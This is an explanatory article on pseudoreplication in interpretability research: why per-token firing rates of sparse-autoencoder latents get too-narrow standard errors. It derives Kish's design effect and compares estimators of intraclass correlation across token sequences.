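# Pseudoreplication in token-level activation statistics: why per-token counts overstate precision

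## Tokens, sequences and what a standard error measures

Pseudoreplication means counting correlated measurements as if they were independent. The term comes from ecology, but the error can arise wherever one source supplies many measurements. A single document given to a language model yields hundreds or thousands, one for each token the model reads. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of these models, often report how frequently an internal component is active as a fraction of all the tokens they examined. The fraction is usually sound, but an error bar that treats every token as a separate trial is usually too narrow, because tokens from the same text resemble one another.

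### Tokens, latents and firing rates

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. As a model processes a token, each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. Single entries in these lists, called neurons, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

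A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the mixture. Its encoder turns the activations at one token into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrated account. Each entry in the list is a latent, which many papers call a feature. A latent fires at a token when its value there exceeds a threshold, normally zero. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows a latent that seems to track idioms. It fires on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers fitted to the activations to detect one chosen property. A probe fires when its output crosses a threshold.

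The firing rate is the fraction of token positions at which the latent, neuron or probe fires. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as an average of zeros and ones:

ω = (1/N) × Σ 1{zₙ > 0}

Here zₙ is the latent's value at token n, the indicator 1{·} equals one when the latent fires and zero otherwise, and N is the number of evaluation batches times the number of tokens in a context. The reported mean rate was 0.44% for latents that reappear reliably when the autoencoder is retrained from a new random start, and 0.18% for latents that almost never reappear.

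Rates this small are normal. Bricken and colleagues called the same quantity feature density and used it in 2023 to judge whether an autoencoder had trained well. They plotted the densities of all latents in a histogram on a logarithmic scale, and one run had peaks near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. In their experience, almost all latents in the denser group were interpretable and almost none in the sparser group were. They suspected that the sparser group was an artifact of training. Typical densities ranged from one token in a thousand to one in a million. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines much denser latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens.

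Measuring something that happens once in a hundred thousand tokens takes a lot of tokens, which are easy to obtain. The samples on Neuronpedia, a website with a dashboard for each latent of many autoencoders, are typical. One dashboard, for a latent in the small model Pythia-70M, lists 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection, for a total of 4,194,304 token positions. Another lists 36,864 prompts of the same length, or 4,718,592 positions. A research paper may use fewer. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) measured activation frequency over 1.31 million held-out tokens and dropped latents that fired fewer than 100 times.

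### The Bernoulli standard error

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if somebody drew the sample again. For a proportion the textbook formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n the number of trials. It rests on a short derivation. Score each token 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it does not. One such score, a Bernoulli trial, has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of n scores is the sum of their n variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If the tokens are independent, every covariance is zero and the sum has variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n² turns the sum into a proportion, and the square root gives the formula. Independence enters at one step only, where the covariances vanish.

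The Pythia dashboard lists an activation density of 0.163%. Over all 4,194,304 positions that would be about 6,840 firings, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.002 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.159% to 0.167%. For a rare latent there is a shortcut: 1 − p is nearly one, so the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about one over the square root of the number of firings. With 6,840 firings that comes to 1.2%. A latent at the 100-firing floor of Lim and colleagues would have a relative error of 10%. (They set the floor for a different reason, to stop their classifier from succeeding merely by spotting dead latents.)

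All of these figures depend on the firings being separate events. The dashboard's 6,840 firings could have occurred once each in 6,840 different prompts, or they could come from about 53 prompts in which the latent fired on all 128 tokens. The density is 0.163% in both cases, and the formula gives the same standard error. But in the second case all the tokens in a prompt give the same result, so the sample holds 32,768 independent observations rather than four million. The standard error is then 0.022 percentage points, which is √128, or about 11, times larger, and the interval runs from 0.12% to 0.21%.

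The second case is extreme but plausible. An automatic labeller described this latent as responding to repeated sequences of a character or string, so it should fire many times in the few documents that contain such a run and hardly at all elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and in one short context they show, it fired on every token. If we know that the latent fired at one position, we can predict much better whether it fired at the adjacent one.

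Dependence of this sort usually distorts the standard error rather than the firing rate itself. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated, so a rate from equally long, randomly chosen prompts is right on average however strongly their tokens cluster. If the prompts vary in length, the rate has a small bias that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. But a standard error that treats the tokens as independent is usually too small, which can make the confidence interval far too narrow. The design effect is the true variance divided by the variance calculated as if the tokens were independent.

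### Hurlbert's leaf bags

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster on a lake bed at a depth of 1 metre or 10 metres. She fills sixteen mesh bags with leaves and puts eight together at one spot at each depth. After a month she weighs the remaining leaves and runs a significance test with eight observations per depth.

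If the test finds a difference, it is a difference between two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed by just as much, but the ecologist cannot tell, because she hasn't measured how decay varies along either depth contour. Hurlbert treats the bags as measuring instruments and the places where the ecologist puts them as the experimental units, and she has only one place at each depth. Eight bags measure decay well at that place, but to draw a conclusion about the depth she has to scatter them along the contour.

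Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication, in analysis-of-variance terms, as testing "with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the measure of random variation that the test compares a difference against. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them. Among the studies that used inferential statistics, the share was 48%. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) puts the number of those studies at 101.

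Tokens correspond to the bags, and sequences (the conversations, documents or prompts that a researcher passes through the model) correspond to the places. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers drew the sample again. Because they choose whole sequences, drawing again means drawing new sequences, so the sequence is the sampling unit. Hurlbert wrote mainly about tests that compare treatments, but counting tokens as independent samples also makes the interval around a single rate too narrow.

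The ecologist who sampled the lake at one spot per depth can recover the missing information only by sampling it again. A token study normally has thousands of sequences, so the data already include the variation between them, and only the analysis is wrong. Hurlbert noted that data can be reanalysed after a purely statistical error, whereas a faulty design requires a new experiment. Activation data can be reanalysed if somebody kept the counts for each sequence, but a pooled firing rate and a token total are not enough.

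Pseudoreplication, in Hurlbert's account, is a mismatch between how data arose and how somebody analyses them. Researchers can therefore collect many tokens from each sequence, and report a sample's size in tokens, without making this mistake. They make it when they use the token total as n in the standard error formula. That total can be arbitrary because it depends on the tokenizer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses evaluation sets of separate Wikipedia articles but gives their target sizes in tokens, from 32,768 to 500,000. These targets refer to GPT-2's tokenizer, and other models may get different counts from the same articles. A tokenizer that split words more finely would raise n and shrink the naive standard error without adding any articles.

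Bricken and colleagues treated tokens from one context as partly redundant when they trained their autoencoders. They took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them so that each training batch would contain diverse text, and they listed "too many tokens per context" as a form of redundancy that affects how many latents go dead. For their visualisations they used 100 million tokens with only 10 from any context, which implies about 10 million contexts. Per token, that sample should provide more information about a firing rate than the dashboard's sample, which uses all 128 positions of each prompt.

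The Bernoulli formula is appropriate for some counts in this literature. To estimate how reliably a latent reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders from different random seeds, took one as the reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match to the latent. They treat this count as binomial, meaning a sum of independent Bernoulli trials, because the seeds are independent. A latent that reappears in three quarters of the runs then has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, which is much larger than the dashboard's 0.002 but much better justified.

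### Three different rates

Hurlbert argued that the experimental unit depends on the claim. Bags of oak and maple leaves mixed together at one spot are enough to compare the two species at that spot. Comparing them at that depth throughout the lake requires several spots, and comparing them in lakes of a certain kind requires several lakes. Similarly, "the firing rate of this latent" can refer to three quantities, and the appropriate standard error depends on which one the writer means.

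The quantity of interest may be the firing rate in a fixed corpus, meaning the share of its 4,194,304 token positions at which the latent fired. If the researcher ran the model on all of them, the rate comes from a complete count and has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence interval. Sampling error returns if the researcher uses a random subset to estimate the rate in the whole corpus.

More often the claim is about text beyond the sample, such as web pages in general or a chatbot's future conversations. We can then estimate the per-token rate, which is the share of all tokens in that population that make the latent fire. The natural estimate is total firings divided by total tokens in the sample, which gives long sequences more weight than short ones.

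A researcher can instead compute a rate for each sequence and take the unweighted mean of those rates. A two-line exchange then counts as much as a fifty-page conversation.

Two sequences are enough to separate the last two quantities.

| | Tokens | Firings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sequence | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Long sequence | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Pooled over tokens | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Mean of the two rates | | | 5.5% |

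Both answers are correct. Somebody who wants to know how much of a model's total processing involves the latent needs 1.9%, and somebody who wants to know how active it is in a typical conversation needs 5.5%. The gap has an exact expression. Write M for the length of a randomly chosen sequence and r for its firing rate. Then

pooled rate = mean of r + Cov(M, r)/mean of M

In the example, the covariance is −18 and the mean length is 500, which lowers the 5.5% by 3.6 percentage points, to 1.9%. The two quantities are equal when length and rate are uncorrelated, and differ most when a latent fires at a higher rate in very short or very long texts. A pooled rate presented as the rate in a typical conversation can therefore be far off as a point estimate, and correcting its standard error won't change the estimate.

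When every sequence has the same length, as on the dashboards, the covariance is zero and the choice makes no difference. But fixing the length also changes the population being measured, since a rate from 128-token prompts describes only 128-token extracts. A latent that becomes active only deep into a long conversation could have a rate near zero on such extracts, with a very small standard error, and still fire often in use. If several prompts come from one document, even the number of prompts overstates the number of independent draws.

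## How clustering changes the variance of a token-level rate

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each and finds that a latent fires on 2% of the 500,000 tokens. The Bernoulli formula gives a standard error of 0.00020. If any two tokens in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error is 0.00101, about five times larger. A weak correlation can increase the standard error this much because each conversation contains so many pairs of tokens.

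### Deriving the design effect

The sample has k sequences of m tokens each. Each token's score of 0 or 1 still has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Any two scores from the same sequence have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation, and scores from different sequences are uncorrelated. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) starts from the same assumptions.

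Within a sequence the covariances no longer vanish. They add ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different tokens:

Var(firings in one sequence) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The sequences are independent, so their variances add, and k sequences have k times this variance. The firing rate is the total number of firings divided by km, which means dividing the variance by (km)²:

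Var(firing rate) = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in front of the bracket is the Bernoulli variance for km independent tokens, and the bracket is the design effect. The survey statistician Leslie Kish set out this formula in his textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) for surveys that question several people in each area to reduce travel. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula still holds with ρ as their average, because the variance depends on the covariances only through their sum.

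In the example, the variance of one conversation's total is the sum of 500 token variances and 249,500 covariances, one for each ordered pair of tokens. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. The standard error is multiplied by its square root, 5.09, which widens the 95% interval from 1.96–2.04% to 1.80–2.20%. The effective sample size is 500,000 / 25.95, or about 19,300 tokens.

If the latent fires at one token, the chance that it also fires at another random token from the same conversation is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.02 and a correlation of ρ = 0.05, that chance is 6.9%, compared with 2% for a random token from any conversation. The average conversation has ten firings. The standard deviation of that count would be about 3 if tokens were independent, but it is about 16 with ρ = 0.05. Since a count can't go below zero, a spread that wide means many conversations have few or no firings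 and some have dozens.

The beta-binomial distribution can model such counts. Each conversation gets its own firing rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and its tokens then fire independently at that rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses it for repeated judgments by a language model and obtains the same design effect. With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.05, the latent would never fire in about 28% of the conversations. If all tokens were independent, that would happen in fewer than one conversation in 20,000.

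Effective sample size reproduces the variance of the rate but not the rest of its distribution. In the same model, one conversation of 500 tokens has an effective size of about 19. A binomial count with 19 trials would be zero 68% of the time, compared with 28% for the model's actual count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates, and advises against using an effective size in an exact binomial interval. The difference matters most for very rare latents, where a researcher may have seen few firings or none.

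Survey statisticians work with similar values of ρ but small clusters. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (Watson, 2020) gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the typical range for surveys and cluster trials. With 20 people per cluster, a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.95. In long token sequences, a correlation too small to notice in a scatter plot can produce a design effect of 2, which halves the effective sample size. This happens at a ρ of only 0.002 for sequences of 500 tokens and 0.0001 for sequences of 10,000.

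Each latent also has its own ρ, so a dataset has no single design effect. Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975) analysed eight fertility surveys in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* and found that ρ varied by a factor of about 100 between variables in the same survey. On the same text, ρ could easily differ as much between a latent for a common punctuation mark and a latent for Arabic script.

### More tokens or more conversations

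The variance formula can be rearranged into two parts:

Var(firing rate) = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)

When ρ is positive, the left-hand part is the variation between sequences and the right-hand part is the variation within them. Longer sequences shrink only the right-hand part, because only that part contains m. In the example, variation between conversations accounts for 96% of the variance, so making the conversations longer could remove at most the other 4%.

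The effective sample size follows from the same expression:

effective size = k/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m approaches zero and the effective size approaches its upper limit, k/ρ, which here is 1,000/0.05 = 20,000. Conversations of 500 tokens give an effective size of 19,300, and conversations of 5,000 tokens would give 19,900. The researcher would process 4.5 million more tokens to gain the equivalent of about 650 independent ones. The effective size reaches half its limit when m = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 19 tokens per conversation.

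Adding conversations has no such limit. If the same 500,000 tokens came from 2,000 conversations of 250 tokens, the design effect would be 13.45 and the standard error 0.00073. Sampling ten tokens from each of 50,000 conversations, as many per context as Bricken and colleagues used for their visualisations, would reduce the design effect to 1.45 and give an effective size of about 345,000, eighteen times that of the original sample. The model may have to process each conversation up to the sampled positions, so the saving in computation may be smaller than the token count suggests.

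Medical researchers meet this ceiling when they can recruit more patients but not more hospitals. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. The trial aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would require 385 independent women per arm for 80% power. If ρ is 0.07, the top of the range in similar trials, 20 teams can't provide more information than 20/0.07, or 286, independent women, however many each team recruits. The smallest rise the trial could then detect was 12 points. If ρ is 0.005, the ceiling is 4,000, and 22 women per team are enough to detect the 10-point rise.

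Their feasibility check also works for tokens. The number of sequences must exceed ρ times the number of independent tokens required. A standard error of 0.0005 at a firing rate of 2% requires 78,400 independent tokens, so with ρ = 0.05 the sample must contain more than 3,920 sequences, however long they are.

The ceiling can be very low when correlation is strong. Zhang and Martinez asked seven language models to judge each item ten times, and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among repeated judgments of the same item on the balanced part of their benchmark. Ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under their fitted model, any number of repetitions would be worth at most two independent judgments, which is 1/ρ at a correlation of 0.50. Repeated answers to one question are likely to agree much more closely than tokens scattered through a conversation.

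### Zero, complete and negative correlation

If ρ = 0, the design effect is 1 and the Bernoulli formula is right. Sharing a sequence does not change the variance as long as the latent's firings at different tokens in it are uncorrelated on average.

If ρ = 1, the latent fires on all or none of a sequence's tokens, as in the extreme version of the dashboard example. The design effect is m and the effective sample size is k. For the 1,000 conversations, the standard error would be 0.0044.

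ρ can be negative, but it can't fall below −1/(m − 1), because a variance can't be negative and so neither can 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 500-token sequences, the bound is about −0.002. At the bound, every sequence has exactly the same number of firings. For example, a latent that fires only on the first token of every 500-token conversation has a rate of 0.2% in any sample of such conversations. Its true standard error is therefore zero, although the Bernoulli formula gives 0.00006.

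Negative correlation short of the bound makes the naive error bar too wide. With ρ = −0.001, the design effect is about 0.5, so 500,000 tokens give the same precision as nearly a million independent ones. *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data* (2026) allows for effective sizes above the nominal size but describes such cases as less common. In text, they would require a latent whose firings are spread more evenly across sequences than expected by chance. Latents tied to a fixed position fit that description, unlike those tied to a topic, language or format.

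### Sequences of different lengths

Real conversations vary in length, but for the pooled rate the derivation needs only one change. Sequence i now has mᵢ tokens and contributes mᵢσ²[1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ] to the variance of the total. Adding these up and dividing by the square of the token total gives

design effect = 1 + (m* − 1)ρ, where m* = Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ

m* is the size-biased mean length, which is the average length of the sequence containing a randomly chosen token, not the average length of a randomly chosen sequence. Gabler and colleagues obtain the same average when every observation has equal weight.

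Suppose half of the 1,000 conversations have 100 tokens and half have 900. The mean length is still 500 tokens and the total still 500,000. But nine tenths of the tokens are in long conversations, so m* is 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 100 = 820. The design effect rises from 25.95 to 41.95, the standard error rises to 0.00128, and the effective size falls to about 11,900.

Chromy (2014), in *Modeling Cluster Design Effects When Cluster Sizes Vary*, writes the size-biased mean in a convenient form:

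m* = mean length × (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. In the example it is 400/500 = 0.8, so 1 + CV² = 1.64, and 500 × 1.64 is again 820. The ceiling on effective size falls by a factor of 1.64, from 20,000 to about 12,200.

Some guides use the ordinary mean instead of m*. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes it as a reasonable approximation when clusters differ in size. The approximation was reasonable in Anglin's simulations, where people supplied either about 3 texts each (standard deviation 1) or about 30 (standard deviation 5), because m* was only 11% or 3% larger than the ordinary mean. In the example above, using the ordinary mean would make the standard error 21% too small. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods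 for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, recommend allowing for variation in cluster size once its coefficient of variation exceeds 0.23. The coefficient for a mixture of short exchanges and long transcripts will usually be far higher.

Unequal lengths also affect the choice between a pooled rate and the mean of per-sequence rates. When firing is unrelated to length, both estimate the same 2%, but in this example the mean of per-sequence rates has a standard error of 0.00104, compared with 0.00128 for the pooled rate. Pooling gives a 900-token conversation nine times the weight of a 100-token one, although at ρ = 0.05 the longer one provides only about 17% more information.

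These results assume that neither ρ nor the firing rate depends on sequence length, and either assumption may be false. The long conversations in the example supply 99% of the pairs of tokens that share a conversation, so the design effect depends almost entirely on the correlation within those conversations. A value of ρ that mainly reflects short conversations could be badly wrong.

A rate that changes with length causes a related problem. Suppose each conversation drawn is equally likely to be short or long, the latent fires on 11% of tokens in short conversations and 1% in long ones, and tokens are independent given the conversation's length. The pooled rate is still 2%. Measured around that 2%, the correlation between tokens is 0.41 in short conversations, where every token is more likely than average to fire, and 0.005 in long ones. A researcher who took the plain average of these two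 values, 0.21, would calculate a design effect of about 172, but the true value is about 9. The formula gives the true value only if the researcher weights each conversation by its number of token pairs, which lowers the average correlation to 0.010.

Valliant, Dever and Kreuter (2015), in *Effects of Cluster Sizes on Variance Components in Two-stage Sampling*, also found that the balance of variation between and within clusters depends heavily on how much cluster sizes vary and on the form of the estimator. For a token study with very uneven sequence lengths, the formula is best suited to planning. Once the data are collected, a standard error computed directly from each sequence's totals avoids assuming a common ρ.

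### Correlation at each distance

Two adjacent tokens may be strongly correlated while two tokens 400 positions apart are barely correlated at all. Because ρ is an average over pairs, it can accommodate this. Write ρ_d for the average correlation between tokens d positions apart. A sequence of m tokens has m − d unordered pairs at that distance, out of m(m − 1)/2 in total, so

ρ = Σ [2(m − d)/(m(m − 1))] × ρ_d

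with the sum running from d = 1 to d = m − 1. Watson uses the same kind of average for households spread over an area. Substituting it into Kish's formula gives the form that is usual for time series:

design effect = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − d/m)ρ_d

In a 500-token sequence, only 0.4% of token pairs are adjacent, so even a high correlation between neighbours adds little to ρ if the correlation fades quickly with distance.

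If the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent tokens and halves with each further step, it drops below 0.01 at a distance of seven tokens, and the design effect is about 3. A constant correlation of 0.05 between all tokens gives a design effect of 25.95. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) includes the general result that, when correlation shrinks by a constant factor φ at each step, the design effect in long sequences approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). This limit is 3 when φ = 0.5.

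The table compares the two patterns for 1,000 conversations.

| Tokens per conversation | Total tokens | Effective size if correlation halves at each step | ρ in that case | Effective size if correlation is 0.05 at every distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 33,800 | 0.0198 | 16,800 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 167,000 | 0.0040 | 19,300 |
| 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,667,000 | 0.0004 | 19,900 |

When correlation is short-range, the effective sample size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, at about a third of the nominal rate. This is consistent with the k/ρ ceiling, because ρ falls as the sequences get longer, which raises the ceiling. *M-CaStLe* (2026), which analyses measurements on a grid in space and time, likewise concludes that correlation between neighbouring grid points reduces the effective sample size by only a constant factor if it fades fast enough.

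A constant correlation arises when something affects the whole sequence, such as its language or subject. If one conversation is in Arabic and another in English, sampling more tokens from either won't average out the difference. A latent can have both a constant correlation and a local one that decays with distance. For example, if the constant part is 0.05 and the local part is 0.475 between neighbours and halves with each further step, the design effect is about 27.8 for 500 tokens and 253 for 5,000. The local part contributes 1.9 in both cases, while the constant part's contribution grows with length. In long sequences, the small correlation between distant tokens therefore increases the variance more than the large correlation between neighbours.

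Some correlations decay to zero, but too slowly for their sum to converge. If ρ_d falls in proportion to 1/√d, the design effect grows roughly as √m, so longer sequences keep adding information at a diminishing rate. A sequence ten times as long provides about three times as much information.

Spacing the sampled tokens out reduces only local dependence. If the correlation between tokens halves with each position, ten adjacent tokens from each conversation have a design effect of 2.6, while ten tokens 50 positions apart have a design effect of almost exactly 1. If every pair of tokens in a conversation has the same correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 at either spacing. A researcher who keeps every fiftieth token and then applies the Bernoulli formula therefore assumes that a conversation's tokens have no shared component.

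When correlation between tokens fades with distance, a published ρ may not apply to sequences of a different length. Kish and colleagues preferred ρ to the design effect because it is more "portable", since the design effect changes with the number of observations per cluster while ρ stays fairly stable. ρ does stay stable on average if a researcher keeps a random subset of the tokens in each sequence, because the expected correlation between pairs is unchanged. But it can change when the sequences themselves get longer. If correlation halves with each token of distance, 128-token prompts have a ρ of 0.0155. Using that value for 500-token conversations gives a design effect of 8.7, when the true one is 3.0.

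## Estimating the intraclass correlation of a latent

The design effect depends on ρ, which a researcher has to estimate separately for each latent. The estimate requires only the length of each sequence in tokens and the number of those tokens on which the latent fired.

### The analysis-of-variance estimator

The usual method compares the variation in firing between sequences with the variation within them. Suppose there are k sequences and N tokens in total, sequence i has mᵢ tokens and firing rate rᵢ, and p̂ is the pooled rate. The two mean squares are

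MSB = Σmᵢ(rᵢ − p̂)²/(k − 1)

MSW = Σmᵢrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(N − k)

If tokens were independent, both would estimate the variance of a single token, p(1 − p), and would differ only by chance. Positive correlation within sequences raises MSB and lowers MSW. When every sequence has m tokens, the estimate is

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW)/[MSB + (m − 1)MSW]

Take four sequences of ten tokens in which a latent fires 6, 2, 0 and 0 times. The pooled rate is 8/40, or 0.2.

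| Sequence | Firings | Rate | 10 × (rate − 0.2)² | 10 × rate × (1 − rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 2.4 | 4.0 |

MSB is 2.4/3 = 0.80 and MSW is 4.0/36 = 0.111. The estimate of ρ is therefore 0.689/1.80, or about 0.38. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.38 = 4.4, so the 40 tokens carry as much information as about 9 independent ones. The standard error of the firing rate rises from 6.3 percentage points to 13.3.

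For sequences of unequal length, m in the formula for ρ̂ becomes

m₀ = (N − Σmᵢ²/N)/(k − 1)

The value of m₀ is slightly below the ordinary mean length. With 500 conversations of 100 tokens and 500 of 900, the mean is 500 and m₀ is 499.7. We use m₀ only to estimate ρ. The design effect requires the size-biased mean, which is 820 for these conversations.

Four sequences are far too few for a usable estimate. Without the first sequence, ρ̂ would be 0.11, and without the second it would be 0.56. The textbook 95% interval for normally distributed measurements, which is only a rough guide for zeros and ones, runs from 0.10 to 0.91. At the lower end of that interval, the 40 tokens carry as much information as about 22 independent ones, and at the upper end, about 4. More tokens per sequence would not help much, because MSB would still be calculated from four sequences. The same problem arises in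 medical trials that randomise whole clinics or schools. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (2024) warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise, especially when there are few clusters.

### Fleiss–Cuzick and beta-binomial estimates

The Fleiss–Cuzick estimator compares MSW directly with the variance implied by the pooled rate:

ρ̂ = 1 − MSW/[p̂(1 − p̂)]

In the example, this estimate is 1 − 0.111/0.16, or 0.31. For sequences of equal length, the analysis-of-variance estimator can also be written as one minus MSW over a total variance, but that total is 0.18 in the example. The extra 0.02 is the estimated variance of p̂, which shrinks as the number of sequences grows, so the two estimates are almost identical with thousands of equally long sequences.

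The beta-binomial model can be fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of p and ρ that make the observed counts most probable.

| Estimator | ρ̂ | Design effect | Effective size of 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | 0.38 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Beta-binomial, maximum likelihood | 0.35 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| Fleiss–Cuzick | 0.31 | 3.8 | 10.7 |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty from having only four sequences. All three estimates may also be too low. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (2024) describes the analysis-of-variance estimator as biased downwards for continuous data, and the Fleiss–Cuzick estimate is lower still when lengths are equal.

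*Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data* (Ridout, Demétrio and Firth, 1999) compared many estimators in an extensive simulation. It identified several as useful, but found that those based on extended quasi-likelihood, an approximation for cases where no full likelihood is available, were substantially biased in some circumstances. *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data using extended quasi-likelihood* (Lee, 2004) showed how a generalised version can remain efficient. *Comparison of methods for estimating the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Wu, Crespi and Wong, 2012) applied five methods, including analysis of variance and Fleiss–Cuzick, to three cancer screening trials.

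*ICCbin* (Hossain and Chakraborty, 2026), a package for the statistical language R, offers sixteen estimators of ρ but does not return estimates outside the range from 0 to 1. If a latent's true ρ is zero, the analysis-of-variance estimate will be negative about half the time. A researcher who averages over many latents without noticing that the negative estimates are missing will overstate the average.

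The other error comes from logistic mixed models, a standard tool for clustered binary data. The correlation they produce is usually on the log-odds scale, but the design effect requires the correlation between the zeros and ones themselves. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that the log-odds correlation was much larger for binary outcomes in British diabetes patients. The gap can be especially large for rare events. If a latent's average rate is 1% and its log odds vary between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log-odds correlation is about 0.07 and the correlation between firings is about 0.003. For 500-token sequences, using the log-odds correlation would give a design effect of about 36, when the correct value is about 2.4. *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation*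 (2020) recommends a linear model with random effects for binary outcomes, because it estimates the correlation between the outcomes without assuming a logistic or similar curve.

Mixed models can also fail to converge. When this happened to the planned logistic model in *A cluster feasibility trial to explore the uptake and use of e-cigarettes*, the researchers used the Fleiss–Cuzick formula instead and estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.0157.

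### Latents that fire in few sequences

Even a sample of thousands of sequences can give an imprecise estimate of ρ if the latent fires in only a handful of them. Suppose a latent fires 150 times in 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens, with all the firings in five conversations (100, 40, 5, 3 and 2). The analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ is 0.15 and the design effect is about 78. If the sample had not included the first conversation, the firing rate would have been 0.010% instead of 0.030%, the estimate of ρ would have been 0.064, and the design effect would have been about 33.

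When a latent is rare, these figures follow from a simple approximation. Write xᵢ for the number of firings in sequence i. Then

design effect ≈ Σxᵢ²/Σxᵢ

Suppose a latent fires 150 times, and the sequence containing a randomly chosen firing has 78 firings on average. Dividing the total by this average gives an effective number of firings, which is about 2. The naive relative error for 150 firings is 8%, but the corrected one is about 72%. A minimum number of total firings, such as the 100 that Lim and colleagues require, therefore doesn't ensure a precise rate. It would help to report how many sequences contain a firing and what share of the firings comes from the sequence with the most.

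The approximation also explains the instability. Because the counts are squared, the sequence with the most firings gets most of the weight. The conversation with 100 firings contributes 86% of Σxᵢ². If such conversations are rare, most small samples contain none, and their estimates of the firing rate and the design effect are both too low. In the extreme case, where a latent fires in only one sequence, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on how often it fired there, and the effective number of firings is one.

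### Intervals and permutation tests for ρ

The most general way to compute a confidence interval for ρ̂ is to resample whole sequences with replacement, recompute ρ̂ for each resample, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. This works badly when one sequence contains most of the firings. A resample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of omitting any particular one, so more than a third of the resamples would lack the conversation with 100 firings. If a latent fired in only one conversation, the same share of resamples would have no firings, and ρ̂ would be undefined for them. ICCbin also provides several formula-based intervals, but these too are limited to information from the sampled sequences.

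A permutation test can be used for the simpler question of whether the apparent clustering could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the zeros and ones across all token positions, keeping the sequence lengths and the total number of firings fixed, and recomputes ρ̂. Repeating this many times gives the values of ρ̂ to expect when sequence membership is irrelevant. For the four short sequences, we can count every arrangement of eight firings among forty positions, and only about one in 600 is at least as uneven as 6, 2, 0, 0. Four sequences are therefore enough to show that the firings are clustered, but too few to show whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.9.

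With a large sample and a common latent, the test detects even mild clustering. For a latent that fires on 2% of tokens in 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens, the estimated design effect after shuffling typically differs from one by only about 0.045. The test is less sensitive for rare latents, and failing to reject the null does not justify the Bernoulli formula.

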